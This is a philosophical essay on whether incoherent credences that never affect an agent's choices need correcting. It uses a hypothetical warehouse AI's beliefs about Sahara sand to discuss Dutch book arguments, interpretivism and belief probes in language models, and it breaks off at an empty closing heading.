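# Incoherent credences about matters that never inform an agent's choices

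## Credences, coherence and beliefs that guide no choice

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, measured from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). Many philosophers and decision theorists hold that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The most familiar arguments for this view are that an agent whose credences break these laws can make choices that leave it worse off however the world turns out. But agents also have beliefs that never inform their choices, and it is hard to see how those beliefs could lead to such losses.

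Suppose that an AI system runs a warehouse. It orders stock, assigns shelves and schedules lorries, and its only goal is to ship goods on time. It also stores a credence of 0.6 that the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, and a credence of 0.6 that the number is even. Neither credence affects anything the system does. No delivery depends on the sand, and nobody offers the system a bet on it or asks for its opinion. Exactly one of the two propositions is true, so by the laws of probability the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Does the system have any reason to correct them? And if its credences about the sand had been coherent, what would have made them so?

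### The laws that the two credences break

Philosophers attach numbers to beliefs because sorting them into belief and disbelief is too coarse. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. When she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she still believes in fusion, but less firmly. Degrees of confidence capture both the difference between her two beliefs and the change in one of them. Titelbaum adds that the numbers don't have to be found in her head to be useful, just as a thermometer is useful even though gas molecules have no numbers attached to them.

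The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the laws as two conditions on a credence function c, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each proposition on which the agent has an opinion:

1. c(⊥) = 0 and c(⊤) = 1, where ⊥ is a contradiction and ⊤ is a tautology, a proposition true in every possible case.
2. c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B), whenever A and B cannot both be true.

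Probabilism is the claim that a rational agent's credences meet these conditions. Some textbooks list the range from 0 to 1 as a further axiom. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats it as a convention of measurement, since a scale from 0 to 100 would work as well.

Let O be the proposition that the number of grains is odd, and E the proposition that it is even. O and E cannot both be true, so condition 2 gives c(O or E) = c(O) + c(E). Every whole number is odd or even, so condition 1 gives c(O or E) = 1. Therefore c(O) + c(E) must equal 1, but the warehouse system's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 sum to 1.2.

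A set of credences is coherent when some probability distribution fits them all. No distribution gives 0.6 to both O and E, so the pair is incoherent, though either credence would be fine alone. The pair violates the rule that Daoust (2020) calls Credal Consistency: an agent with credence X in a proposition has credence 1 − X in its negation. The rule doesn't determine how to repair the pair. The system could become coherent by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.5 and 0.5. Moving to 0.99 and 0.01 would also make it coherent, but it would be unreasonable to be that confident about the sand.

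### Logical omniscience and a distant digit of pi

Condition 1 requires certainty about every tautology, including those nobody has identified as tautologies. Together, the two conditions also require equal credence in any two logically equivalent propositions, and rule out being more confident in a proposition than in anything that follows from it. An agent that met all these requirements would be logically omniscient, meaning it would be certain of every logical truth and would recognise every consequence of what it believed.

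Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, finds the demand natural in the problems to which Bayesians first applied their theory, such as estimating the bias of a coin, where anyone who understands the set-up can easily see the logical relations. In other cases it clashes with ordinary judgment. His example is a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and must determine the status of the formula (((p → q) → p) → p). It is a tautology, so probabilism requires credence 1 in it from the start. Yet a student who is unsure at first, and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true, does not seem at all irrational.

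Suppose the warehouse system also has credences about the quintillionth decimal digit of pi, which it has never computed. It gives credence 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits. These credences add up to 1, and they form a probability distribution if one treats the ten digits as open possibilities. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so a logically omniscient agent would give credence 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the rest.

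The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem for a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage, called the difficulty "entirely general". Savage's gambler could win or lose money depending on the answer, whereas the warehouse system has nothing at stake. The computation required also differs, since one subtraction would make the credences about Sahara sand coherent, while finding the digit of pi would take an enormous computation.

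### When a credence is idle

A credence is idle if changing it to any other value, with the agent's other credences held fixed, would not change the agent's choice in any situation it will face. Let D(c, s) be what the agent chooses in situation s when its credences are c. The credence in p is idle over a set of situations S if D(c′, s) = D(c, s) for every s in S and every credence function c′ that differs from c only in the value it gives to p.

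"Choice" here includes answering a question and deciding what to compute next, as well as moving pallets. The other credences stay fixed only at the moment of the swap. If the agent would later infer something from the new value and act on that inference, the credence was not idle.

The test for a pair of credences has to replace both at once. Imagine a system that buys a sand-counting machine unless its credences in O and E are both below 0.5. If both are 0.6, lowering only one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the purchase. Each credence passes the test alone, even though together they determine whether the system buys the machine. In the Sahara case, both credences can change at once to any values, and the lorries still leave on the same schedule.

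How strong a claim of idleness is depends on which situations S contains.

- *Idle now.* S contains only the present situation. Most beliefs are idle in this sense most of the time. The system's credence that the door of a loading bay will jam makes no difference while it is reordering packing tape, and a good deal of difference when a lorry backs up to that bay.
- *Idle for life.* S contains every situation that the agent will in fact face. This is what "idle" means when it stands alone, and it is true of the sand credences by stipulation.
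- *Idle in every possible situation.* S contains every situation that the agent could face. The sand credences do not meet this standard. A customer could offer the warehouse a contract that pays out if the number of grains is odd, and whether the system accepted might then depend on whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.1. An offer of this kind is conceivable for almost any proposition, so an agent that acts on its beliefs at all will have few credences, if any, that are idle to this degree.

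Whether a credence will ever inform a choice depends on the agent's future, which the agent may not know. A system can be nearly sure, but not certain, that none of its choices will ever depend on its credences about the Sahara.

Whether a credence is idle also depends on what the agent wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines two artificial intelligences, each with a single final goal. One wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and the other wants to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. If the first wanted to count the Sahara's grains instead, a credence about their total would bear directly on its work. The second, if it keeps going, will have to calculate the quintillionth digit, so a credence about that digit bears on its work too.

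### Having a reason and having an explanation

It is easy to confuse the question of whether an agent has a reason to make its idle credences coherent with the question of what would explain their being coherent. A reason counts in favour of a change, while an explanation describes how things came to be as they are and need not include anything that counted in favour of them.

A program might store only its credence that the grain count is odd, and calculate its credence that the count is even by subtracting that number from 1. The subtraction fully explains why the two credences always add up to 1, and the program needs no reason to be coherent about sand. So showing that an agent has no reason to be coherent does not show that it will be incoherent. An agent can also have a reason to improve its credences and fail to do so. If it stands to win or lose a lot of money on a digit of pi, it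 may have an excellent reason to become certain of that digit, but remain uncertain because it lacks the computing power.

Philosophers disagree about whether even human beings have a reason to be coherent. Daoust reports that John Broome is convinced that requirements such as Credal Consistency are normative but has found no satisfactory argument that they are. In *Why be rational* (2005), Kolodny argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. He attributes the pressure people feel to be rational to their beliefs about what they have reason to think or do. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he describes as a myth the idea that there are requirements demanding only that beliefs and intentions be formally coherent.

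An outcome-based motive is a reason to change a belief only because of results the agent wants in the world. Schwarz considers an offer of a million pounds to anyone who believes that the moon is made of cheese. The offer gives people an outcome-based motive to believe this. The belief would be useful, but it would still be irrational as a belief about the moon. The agent seems to have no outcome-based motive to change the sand credences.

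### What the question means for predictions about AI

Several writers have predicted that advanced AI systems will make themselves coherent, and they base this prediction on the systems' outcome-based motives. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement.

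*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) criticises the usual argument, which runs as follows. Theorems show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which do worse than some other strategy available to it. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies, so they will be representable as maximising expected utility.

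Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, shows how incoherent credences lead to a dominated strategy. For example, someone might give a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If offered 0.8 apples for heads and 0.8 apples for tails in exchange for one apple, this person would value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accept it, but would be certain to lose 0.2 apples. Anyone who wants apples therefore has a reason to correct those credences. The warehouse system's credences about sand have the same defect, but the system makes no trades based on them.

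Omohundro (2009) anticipated something close to this gap in *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008. He observed that economic competition and natural selection put pressure only on behaviour that rivals are currently exploiting. He argued that a self-improving AI would instead examine its own structure for all possible vulnerabilities and remove every irrationality, provided that this did not take too many resources. Such a system would try to remove the incoherence in the sand credences, because a situation in which they mattered is at least possible.

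An outcome-based motive probably doesn't reach that far. An agent that maximises expected utility weighs a vulnerability by the chance that it will cause a loss. If the warehouse system is certain that nobody will ever offer it a contract on sand, the repair is worth nothing to it, and if it is almost certain, very little. Omohundro's own account of how such systems would divide their resources supports this. Each use of resources, including effort spent on mathematical theorems, should make the same marginal contribution to expected utility, and work on the quintillionth digit of pi would contribute nothing to getting goods out on time.

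Bostrom grants that incoherent credences expose an agent to a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose whatever happens. He denies that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove all their incoherence, because an agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or that refuses bets as a policy, stands to lose little. He also notes that in the standard models, information that will never affect a decision has zero value to the agent. Those models assume that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind.

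Arbital's undated article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* does not base its prediction on the agent's motives alone. Programmers who dislike waste, or a training process that rewards success, could also remove incoherence. However, these pressures act through recognisable losses, and the article concedes a possible loophole for incoherences that do the agent no damage and so are not worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. The Sahara credences fit that description. If people can reasonably care about sand, these credences are also a counterexample to the article's suggestion that any predictable violation large enough for people to care about will do enough damage to be worth removing.

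Other assessments claim less for the theorems. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's argument, objects that a theorem about exploitability does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it. An exception for idle credences makes no difference to someone who only wants to forecast what an AI will do, since by definition these credences change none of its actions. It matters more to someone who plans to consult the system on subjects it has never had to act on, and expects its beliefs about them to be as coherent as the beliefs it does act on.

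If outcomes cannot explain coherence among credences that guide no choice, the remaining candidates are a truth norm and a by-product explanation. A truth norm is the claim that beliefs ought to be true or accurate whether or not this serves the believer's goals. It would give the warehouse system a reason to repair its credences about sand, but it would explain a repair only if the system responded to the norm. On a by-product explanation, coherence results from how an agent's beliefs are produced, without anyone aiming at it for each belief. This could explain why a system has coherent credences about sand even if it has no reason to have them.

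## Whether a state that guides no choice counts as a credence

Many philosophers explain what a credence is by its effect on choice. The warehouse system's two entries of 0.6 about the Sahara's sand have no such effect, though it seems natural to call them credences. If a credence is only a disposition to choose, the system may have no credences about the sand, and so none to repair.

### What hypothetical choices settle

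The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, puts the idea as a formula. Let β be a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise, and let U measure how much the agent values each result. Expected utility theory gives:

U(β) = P(p) · U($1) + P(not-p) · U($0)

If the credences in p and not-p add up to 1, this rearranges to:

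P(p) = (U(β) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

An agent with credence 0.6 in p values a bet on p at six tenths of the way from nothing to the prize. Elliott thinks this captures something basic about how credence relates to preference, but does not offer it as a definition, since people follow expected utility theory only roughly.

In Savage's theory, a credence can have a definite value even if the agent never faces a bet or any other choice that depends on it. His representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function, paired with a utility function, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The preferences range over "acts", and Savage counted every function from states of the world to outcomes as an act. One such act sends every lorry out on time if the number of grains is odd and none if it is even. The warehouse system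 will never face that option, but suppose it would be indifferent between that act and one that sends every lorry out on time if a fair ten-sided die lands on 1 to 6 and none otherwise. Then its credence that the number is odd is 0.6. Elliott reports that critics find this large set of acts one of the least plausible parts of the theory.

Incoherent credences are harder to accommodate. Suppose the system would also be indifferent between the die and a bet on an even number. Savage's conditions require an agent that finds "odd" exactly as likely as 1 to 6 to find "even" exactly as likely as 7 to 10. Since this system also finds "even" as likely as 1 to 6, it would have to find 7 to 10 as likely as 1 to 6, and it doesn't. Its preferences therefore violate the conditions, and the theorem gives it no credences. The betting formula has a problem too, because its derivation assumed that the two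 credences sum to 1. When both are 0.6, the value of the bet depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If winning nothing has utility 10 and winning the prize has utility 11, the bet has a value of 0.6 × 11 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.6, which is more than the value of the prize.

As Elliott points out, Ramsey and Savage both accepted that people can break the conditions of their theorems and still have partial beliefs. The theorems measure only the credences of coherent agents. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped reading subjective probability psychologically and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On that reading, the warehouse system is an agent that the theory doesn't fit.

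### Two credence functions that fit the same choices

Interpretivism is the view that an agent has whatever credences the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. In its strictest form, the interpreter may use only what the agent actually does. Suppose the warehouse system gives credence 0.7 to a lorry's arriving on time, and decides on that basis whether to call in a night shift. Here are two probability functions that an interpreter might ascribe to it:

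| | On time, odd | On time, even | Late, odd | Late, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Function B | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Credence functions A and B both assign 0.7 to the lorry being on time, but A assigns 0.5 to the number of grains of sand being odd and B assigns 0.9. The system cares only about deliveries, so every option has the same expected utility under A as under B. New evidence doesn't distinguish them either. If the system learns that the lorry has broken down, both functions assign 1 to its being late, and their credences about the sand don't change. The system's behaviour also fits an incoherent credence of 0.6 in odd and 0.6 in even, provided that its calculations never use these credences, and it fits having no opinion about the sand.

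In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) proves a general result of this kind. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if no evidence the agent could receive and no action it could take distinguishes between them. Any two interpretations that assign the same probability and value to each cell predict the same choices, whatever the agent learns. Within a cell, the interpreter can spread the probability evenly, assign it all to one world or leave the probabilities of individual worlds undefined.

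The result also casts doubt on using hypothetical bets to ascribe credences. If a customer offered a contract that paid out on an odd number, the system's signature and the customer's payment would both be local events. An interpreter could explain the signature by the system's confidence that the customer would pay, without ascribing to it any opinion about the desert. Williams doesn't conclude that people have no thoughts about distant things. The result could equally show that a correct interpretation must meet further constraints.

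The philosopher David Lewis proposed a principle of charity as a tie-breaker. When an agent's behaviour fits more than one set of attitudes, the interpreter should ascribe the attitudes that would be reasonable given the agent's history of evidence. The warehouse system has no evidence about the sand, so an interpreter following this principle would probably ascribe credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The system would then count as coherent, but only because the interpreter chose coherent numbers. Incoherence among credences that guide no choice would be almost impossible, whatever the system had in its memory. Without such a tie-breaker, there may be no fact about which credences the system has.

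### The Zen monk and Elliott's reply

Realists about internal representations hold that a credence is a state inside the agent that exists whether or not it guides any choice. Konek describes the disagreement in *Comparative Probabilities*. Savage and the statistician Bruno de Finetti hold that being more confident in X than in Y is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y. The philosopher James Joyce holds that it is a separate judgment that helps to explain such preferences. On this view, two agents in a state of nirvana could be indifferent between all prospects and still disagree about which of two propositions was more likely.

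Eriksson and Hájek, in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in asking him to bet. They argue that if such a monk is even conceptually possible, preferences cannot be part of what credences are.

Elliott accepts that the monk is possible and that an agent's present preferences don't always determine its credences. Two monks, Zee and Zed, might both want nothing but have different credences in p. Since U($1) = U($0) for both, neither prefers any bet to any other. Lewis's principle of charity may not distinguish them either, if they have lived the same life and had the same evidence. Elliott proposes asking what each monk would prefer if he kept his credences but acquired different desires.

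Elliott illustrates this with Robo, a robot with one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Different pairs of settings can produce the same behaviour, but an engineer who can see inside could hold the belief compartment fixed, try every setting of the desire compartment and record the resulting preferences. Elliott argues that two different credence functions, P and P*, would give different records, because they must differ on some proposition p. The engineer can set the desires so that a prize is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and some sure outcome is worth exactly P(p). If Robo's credences are P, it is then indifferent between the sure outcome and a gamble that yields the prize if p and nothing otherwise, but not if they are P*. The warehouse system needs less tampering than the monk, because it already has desires. We need only imagine an option whose effect on deliveries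 depends on the sand.

This seems a good answer to Eriksson and Hájek. An account can tie credences to preferences and still allow for the monk, as long as the preferences include those he would have with other desires. But the answer is a large concession to realism, because it requires an internal state that stays the same while the desires change. Elliott accepts this and calls the resulting view realist, but an interpreter who looks only at behaviour can't use the answer.

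The reply is also less secure for incoherent credences. The argument about Robo compares credence functions that the background decision theory permits, and many decision theories permit only probability functions. Elliott leaves the choice of theory open, noting that some alternatives to expected utility theory use probabilities that don't add up in the usual way. One could also value each bet separately, multiplying the prize by the credence in winning it. The warehouse system would then be indifferent between a sure 0.6 of a prize and a bet that pays the whole prize if the number is odd. It would also be indifferent between that sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the whole prize if the number is even. Together these preferences would reveal its incoherence.

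But hypothetical choices reveal an agent's current credences only if being offered the choice wouldn't change them. Suppose a system's credences in a claim and its negation, one of which is 0.6, don't add up to 1. If it subtracted 0.6 from 1 and corrected the other credence as soon as someone offered it a contract, it would choose as if it had been coherent all along.

### Roles other than guiding choice

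The philosopher David Christensen objected that credences do more than explain preferences. Someone may do well at a party because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he doubts that he can win. Neither effect comes from weighing costs and benefits. Credences also respond to evidence. Christensen found it suspicious to define credence by just one of these many connections.

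Elliott agrees that these roles belong in a full account, but gives the link with preference more weight. In a toy model, a state scores 3 points for playing role A, 2 for role B and 1 for role C, and needs at least 4 points to count as a credence. To qualify, a state must therefore play role A and at least one other role. Elliott thinks guiding preference is something like role A. A child may have overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet and still act as if there were one. People take the child to believe in the werewolf, and so give behaviour priority over evidence.

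The toy model shows that one can accept Christensen's examples and still treat preference as essential, but it doesn't prove that one must, because the result depends on the weights. If each role scored 2, a state could qualify by playing B and C alone. Elliott has a better argument that preference is essential, based on measurement. A theory of credence should explain why it makes sense to call one belief twice as strong as another, and the betting formula explains this while confidence at parties does not. Elliott acknowledges rival explanations, though, such as those that start from judgments about which of two propositions is more likely.

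The argument from measurement doesn't require every credence to guide a choice. On Elliott's final view, a state is a credence because of the role such states play in a typical, well-functioning member of the agent's kind. A single AI system may not belong to a kind, but it may have thousands of other credences. If the warehouse system multiplies the number beside "the lorry will be late" by the cost of a late lorry, it is using that number as a probability. The number beside "the grain count is odd" can get its meaning from the same arrangement, even if the system never uses it in a calculation.

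### What an unused representation in a language model lacks

Engineers can read the warehouse system's entries from a labelled table. A language model has no such table, so researchers first have to find out which of its internal states, if any, are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets would reveal them, because a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. They propose to look inside instead, and give four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

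- *Accuracy.* The representation is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence.* It roughly obeys logic or the laws of probability, gives the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity.* The same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- *Use.* The model tends to draw on the representation, as it would on a belief, in working out what to output.

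Their example for coherence is close to the Sahara case. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the number must be even or odd, so researchers can check a model's coherence on the question without knowing the answer. Coherence alone doesn't identify a belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be roughly coherent. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes, small programs that other researchers had trained to read truth or falsity from a model's internal activity. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the set included negated sentences.

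Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Some representations of truth pass such tests. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which interventions along a "truth direction" made models more truthful.

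Other states that a probe can read have little or no effect on a model's output. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, a probe told true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, but removing what the probe had found changed the model's output in only 3 cases, no more than removing an unrelated word did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in vision models that count objects. In the final layers, the parts of the network that represent the objects carried accurate information about the count but had no influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such unused information may be left over from earlier processing.

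When a model relies on a representation, its mistakes give researchers evidence of what the representation is about. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether a pattern that nothing in the model uses represents the truth of a sentence or something that merely tends to accompany truth. A probe can turn either into a number between 0 and 1. Even for probes that work well, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the numbers as estimates of how far a model's representations support a claim, not as readings of a unique set of credences.

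In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease and a game with hidden roles. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision such as whether to take a bet. They then tried to predict a model's remaining answers from a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. This weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's case against behavioural evidence, though Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

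Their method is less suited to finding incoherence because it uses one number, z, for the proposition, which leaves 1 − z for its negation. A model that held 0.6 for both would seem hard to predict rather than seem to have two incompatible credences. The method also requires asking the model about the proposition, so a belief that no earlier prompt had involved would begin to guide an output as soon as the researchers asked about it.

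Whether a representation that guides no choice counts as a credence therefore depends on why it guides none. If the warehouse system's planner can look up any entry in its table, and never looks up the entries about the sand only because no contract mentions it, then the two entries of 0.6 are incoherent credences. But if an old program wrote the two numbers to a file that the planner has no way to read, they are not the system's credences.

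## How betting losses penalise incoherence and where the penalty stops

If the warehouse system's planner can look up its two entries of 0.6, a customer who sells it the right bets on the sand is certain to profit. The best-known argument for coherence starts from losses of this kind. But the argument applies only if somebody makes the trades, and the system never trades on the sand.

### Two tickets on the Sahara

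Suppose that a customer does offer the system two tickets. One pays an hour of lorry time if the number of grains is odd, and the other pays an hour if it is even. The system wants lorry time, and every extra hour is worth the same to it. With a credence of 0.6 in each proposition, it values each ticket at 0.60 hours and will pay that much for it. Its gains and losses, in hours, are:

| | Number is odd | Number is even |
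|---|---|---|
| Ticket on odd, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Ticket on even, bought for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Both tickets | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Each ticket looks fair by the system's own credences. The system assigns a 0.6 chance to gaining 0.40 hours and a 0.4 chance to losing 0.60, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. But it stakes 1.20 hours on the two tickets together and exactly one of them returns an hour, so it loses 0.20 hours, or twelve minutes, whatever is true of the sand.

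These two bets are a Dutch book. The customer doesn't need to know anything about the Sahara to set it up. If the credences were both 0.4, the customer would buy the tickets from the system instead, and the system would take in 0.80 hours and hand over 1. When the two credences add up to t, the sure loss is the prize multiplied by the difference between t and 1.

Susan Vineberg gives the general result, the Dutch book theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. A betting quotient is the price of a ticket divided by its prize. If an agent's betting quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. Bruno de Finetti identified credences with betting quotients and called credences "coherent" if they allow no such set of bets.

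The theorem alone does not justify coherence, because coherent agents might be just as vulnerable. Hájek makes a comparison in the handbook chapter *Dutch Book Arguments*: the fact that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die is no reason to keep it, since everyone who keeps it will die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. If betting quotients obey the laws of probability, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

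For the Sahara pair, the converse has a two-line proof. Let p be the credence in odd and 1 − p the credence in even, and let the prizes be a and b, where a negative prize means that the system sells the ticket.

- If the number is odd, the system gains (a − b)(1 − p).
- If the number is even, it gains −(a − b)p.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, these two amounts cannot both be negative. Changing the credences to 0.6 and 0.4, or to any other coherent pair, would therefore protect the system from a sure loss on these tickets.

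A customer would find it harder to guarantee the system a loss on the quintillionth digit of pi. The system gives credence 0.1 to each possible digit, so all ten tickets together cost exactly 1, and one of them pays 1. To be certain of a profit, the customer would have to compute the digit and buy the ticket on it for 0.1.

### Where idleness breaks the chain

In the story of the two tickets, the credences cause the loss in steps:

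credence → price → trade → loss

The credence of 0.6 leads the system to price a ticket at 0.60. That price leads it to accept the customer's offer, and the two accepted offers together produce the loss. Any of these steps can fail. Hájek notes, for example, that the price can differ from the credence when nobody could verify the proposition. Nobody is going to count the grains of sand in the Sahara, so a ticket on their number might never pay out, and the system could value it at nothing however confident it was.

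Idle credences never lead to a trade. The system may never work out a price, or it may have a price that nobody asks for. Either way, replacing its credences of 0.6 and 0.6 about the sand with a coherent 0.6 and 0.4 would change none of its choices. If its credences affect the world only through its choices, the results would also be the same, including how much lorry time it wastes over its life.

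This is compatible with the Dutch book theorem. Vineberg points out that the theorem's "sure loss" would follow if somebody placed and settled the bets. Somebody could in principle exploit the warehouse system this way, but nobody ever does.

### No bookmaker, or one the agent refuses

Bostrom notes that an agent has little to lose from incoherence if it expects no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. Critics have long raised the same objection to the Dutch book argument for people. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book with the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Staying away from Venice removes that possibility, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A sensible traveller considers how likely such a death is, and an agent should likewise consider how likely it is to meet a clever bookmaker.

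If the system refused every bet on sand, its credences about sand would not affect its choices even if customers offered such bets, because it would refuse whether its credence was 0.1 or 0.6.

One reply is to imagine a forced betting situation, in which an agent must post odds and an opponent then decides which side of each bet to take and for how much. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that incoherence is irrational in such a situation, and tried to generalise from there. Vineberg doubts both steps. The opponent might choose the bets so that the agent wins. More importantly, the agent can post odds that differ from its credences. The warehouse system could keep its two entries of 0.6, quote 0.50 for each ticket, and avoid a sure loss. The agent's prices expose it to that loss, and it can correct them without correcting its beliefs. A credence that determined the odds in a forced bet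 would also not be idle, so the forced case is a poor guide to idle credences such as those about the sand.

Incoherence can also bring a sure gain. If a generous customer bought both tickets from the system at 0.60 each, the system would collect 1.20 hours and pay out 1. Hájek gives the name "Czech Book" to the parallel argument that one ought to be incoherent to profit from such customers. He blocks it by counting better-than-fair bets as acceptable, as well as fair ones. A coherent system with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell both tickets at 0.60 and gain the same 0.20. Incoherence therefore gives the first system no advantage with generous customers and exposes it to losses with ruthless ones, but idle credences involve no customers of either kind.

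### The sure loss as a sign of inconsistency

The Dutch book argument needs a further premise to get from losing bets to the conclusion that credences are irrational. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) calls this premise the "Domination Thesis", which says that credences are irrational if they mandate a series of decisions that is certain to leave the agent worse off than some other series would. Credences can mandate a decision that the agent never has to make. On this reading, the sand credences are irrational even if no ticket ever goes on sale. It remains to be explained why a decision the agent never makes would matter.

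The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt answer that the bookmaker only dramatises a fault the agent already has. The two tickets together pay one hour of lorry time whatever happens, so buying both amounts to buying a guaranteed hour. The system values a guaranteed hour at 1 but the two tickets at 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency", which he defines as giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing".

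The charge assumes that a set of bets is worth the sum of what its members are worth, and this often fails for money. Vineberg describes a man with four dollars who needs two of them for his bus fare. He might take either of two wagers that each cost two dollars, but not both, because he could lose his fare. This problem doesn't arise for the warehouse system, since every hour is worth the same to it. But the system could value the pair of tickets as a whole at one hour, because the pair pays exactly that. Its credences would still add up to 1.2, but that valuation would no longer reveal this.

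Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom but disagrees with Skyrms and Armendt about the underlying defect. He argues that someone who thinks P more likely than "P or Q" has made a mistake in their beliefs, not in their preferences. He imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences at all. If they made this mistake, something would surely be wrong with their beliefs, and it would be strained to locate the problem in the preferences they would have if they ever came to have any.

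Christensen therefore connects credences to bets by justification instead of causation. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions" odds of two to one as fair, other things being equal, even if the agent has no inclination to bet. If one can work out from a set of odds alone how to inflict a sure loss, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a conclusive proof. In later work he applied the argument first to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone.

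Vineberg objects that a belief doesn't sanction a bet without help from preferences. The simple agent example shows only that a combination of beliefs and preferences is defective, and the same beliefs might be harmless when combined with other preferences. On her reading, incoherence is an "evaluative defect" in an agent who has incoherent credences and values bets by multiplying prizes by credences. She adds that little suggests credences must always be connected to the valuing of bets in this way.

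Vineberg's reading applies to the sand credences if the system would price sand tickets from its table, even if nobody offers them, because the fault is in the valuations and not in their results. Christensen's reading would also apply to a system that stored beliefs and valued nothing. It seems the more natural account of what is wrong with 0.6 and 0.6, since one can see the mistake without thinking about lorry time. It is also more contested, because it depends on an intuition about what beliefs sanction.

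Neither reading supplies an outcome-based motive for repair, because the warehouse system would ship exactly as many goods on time afterwards as before. A system that also wanted consistent valuations would gain something from the repair, but that would be an additional goal, and the argument gives no reason to expect a system to have it. Hájek reports another of Christensen's examples, in which the "Bayesian Thought Police" torture everyone who breaks the laws of probability. People would then have an excellent practical reason to obey those laws, but this would not show that incoherent beliefs were bad as beliefs. Likewise, even if incoherent beliefs are bad as beliefs, an agent may have no practical reason to change them.

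### Whether self-improving systems would remove it

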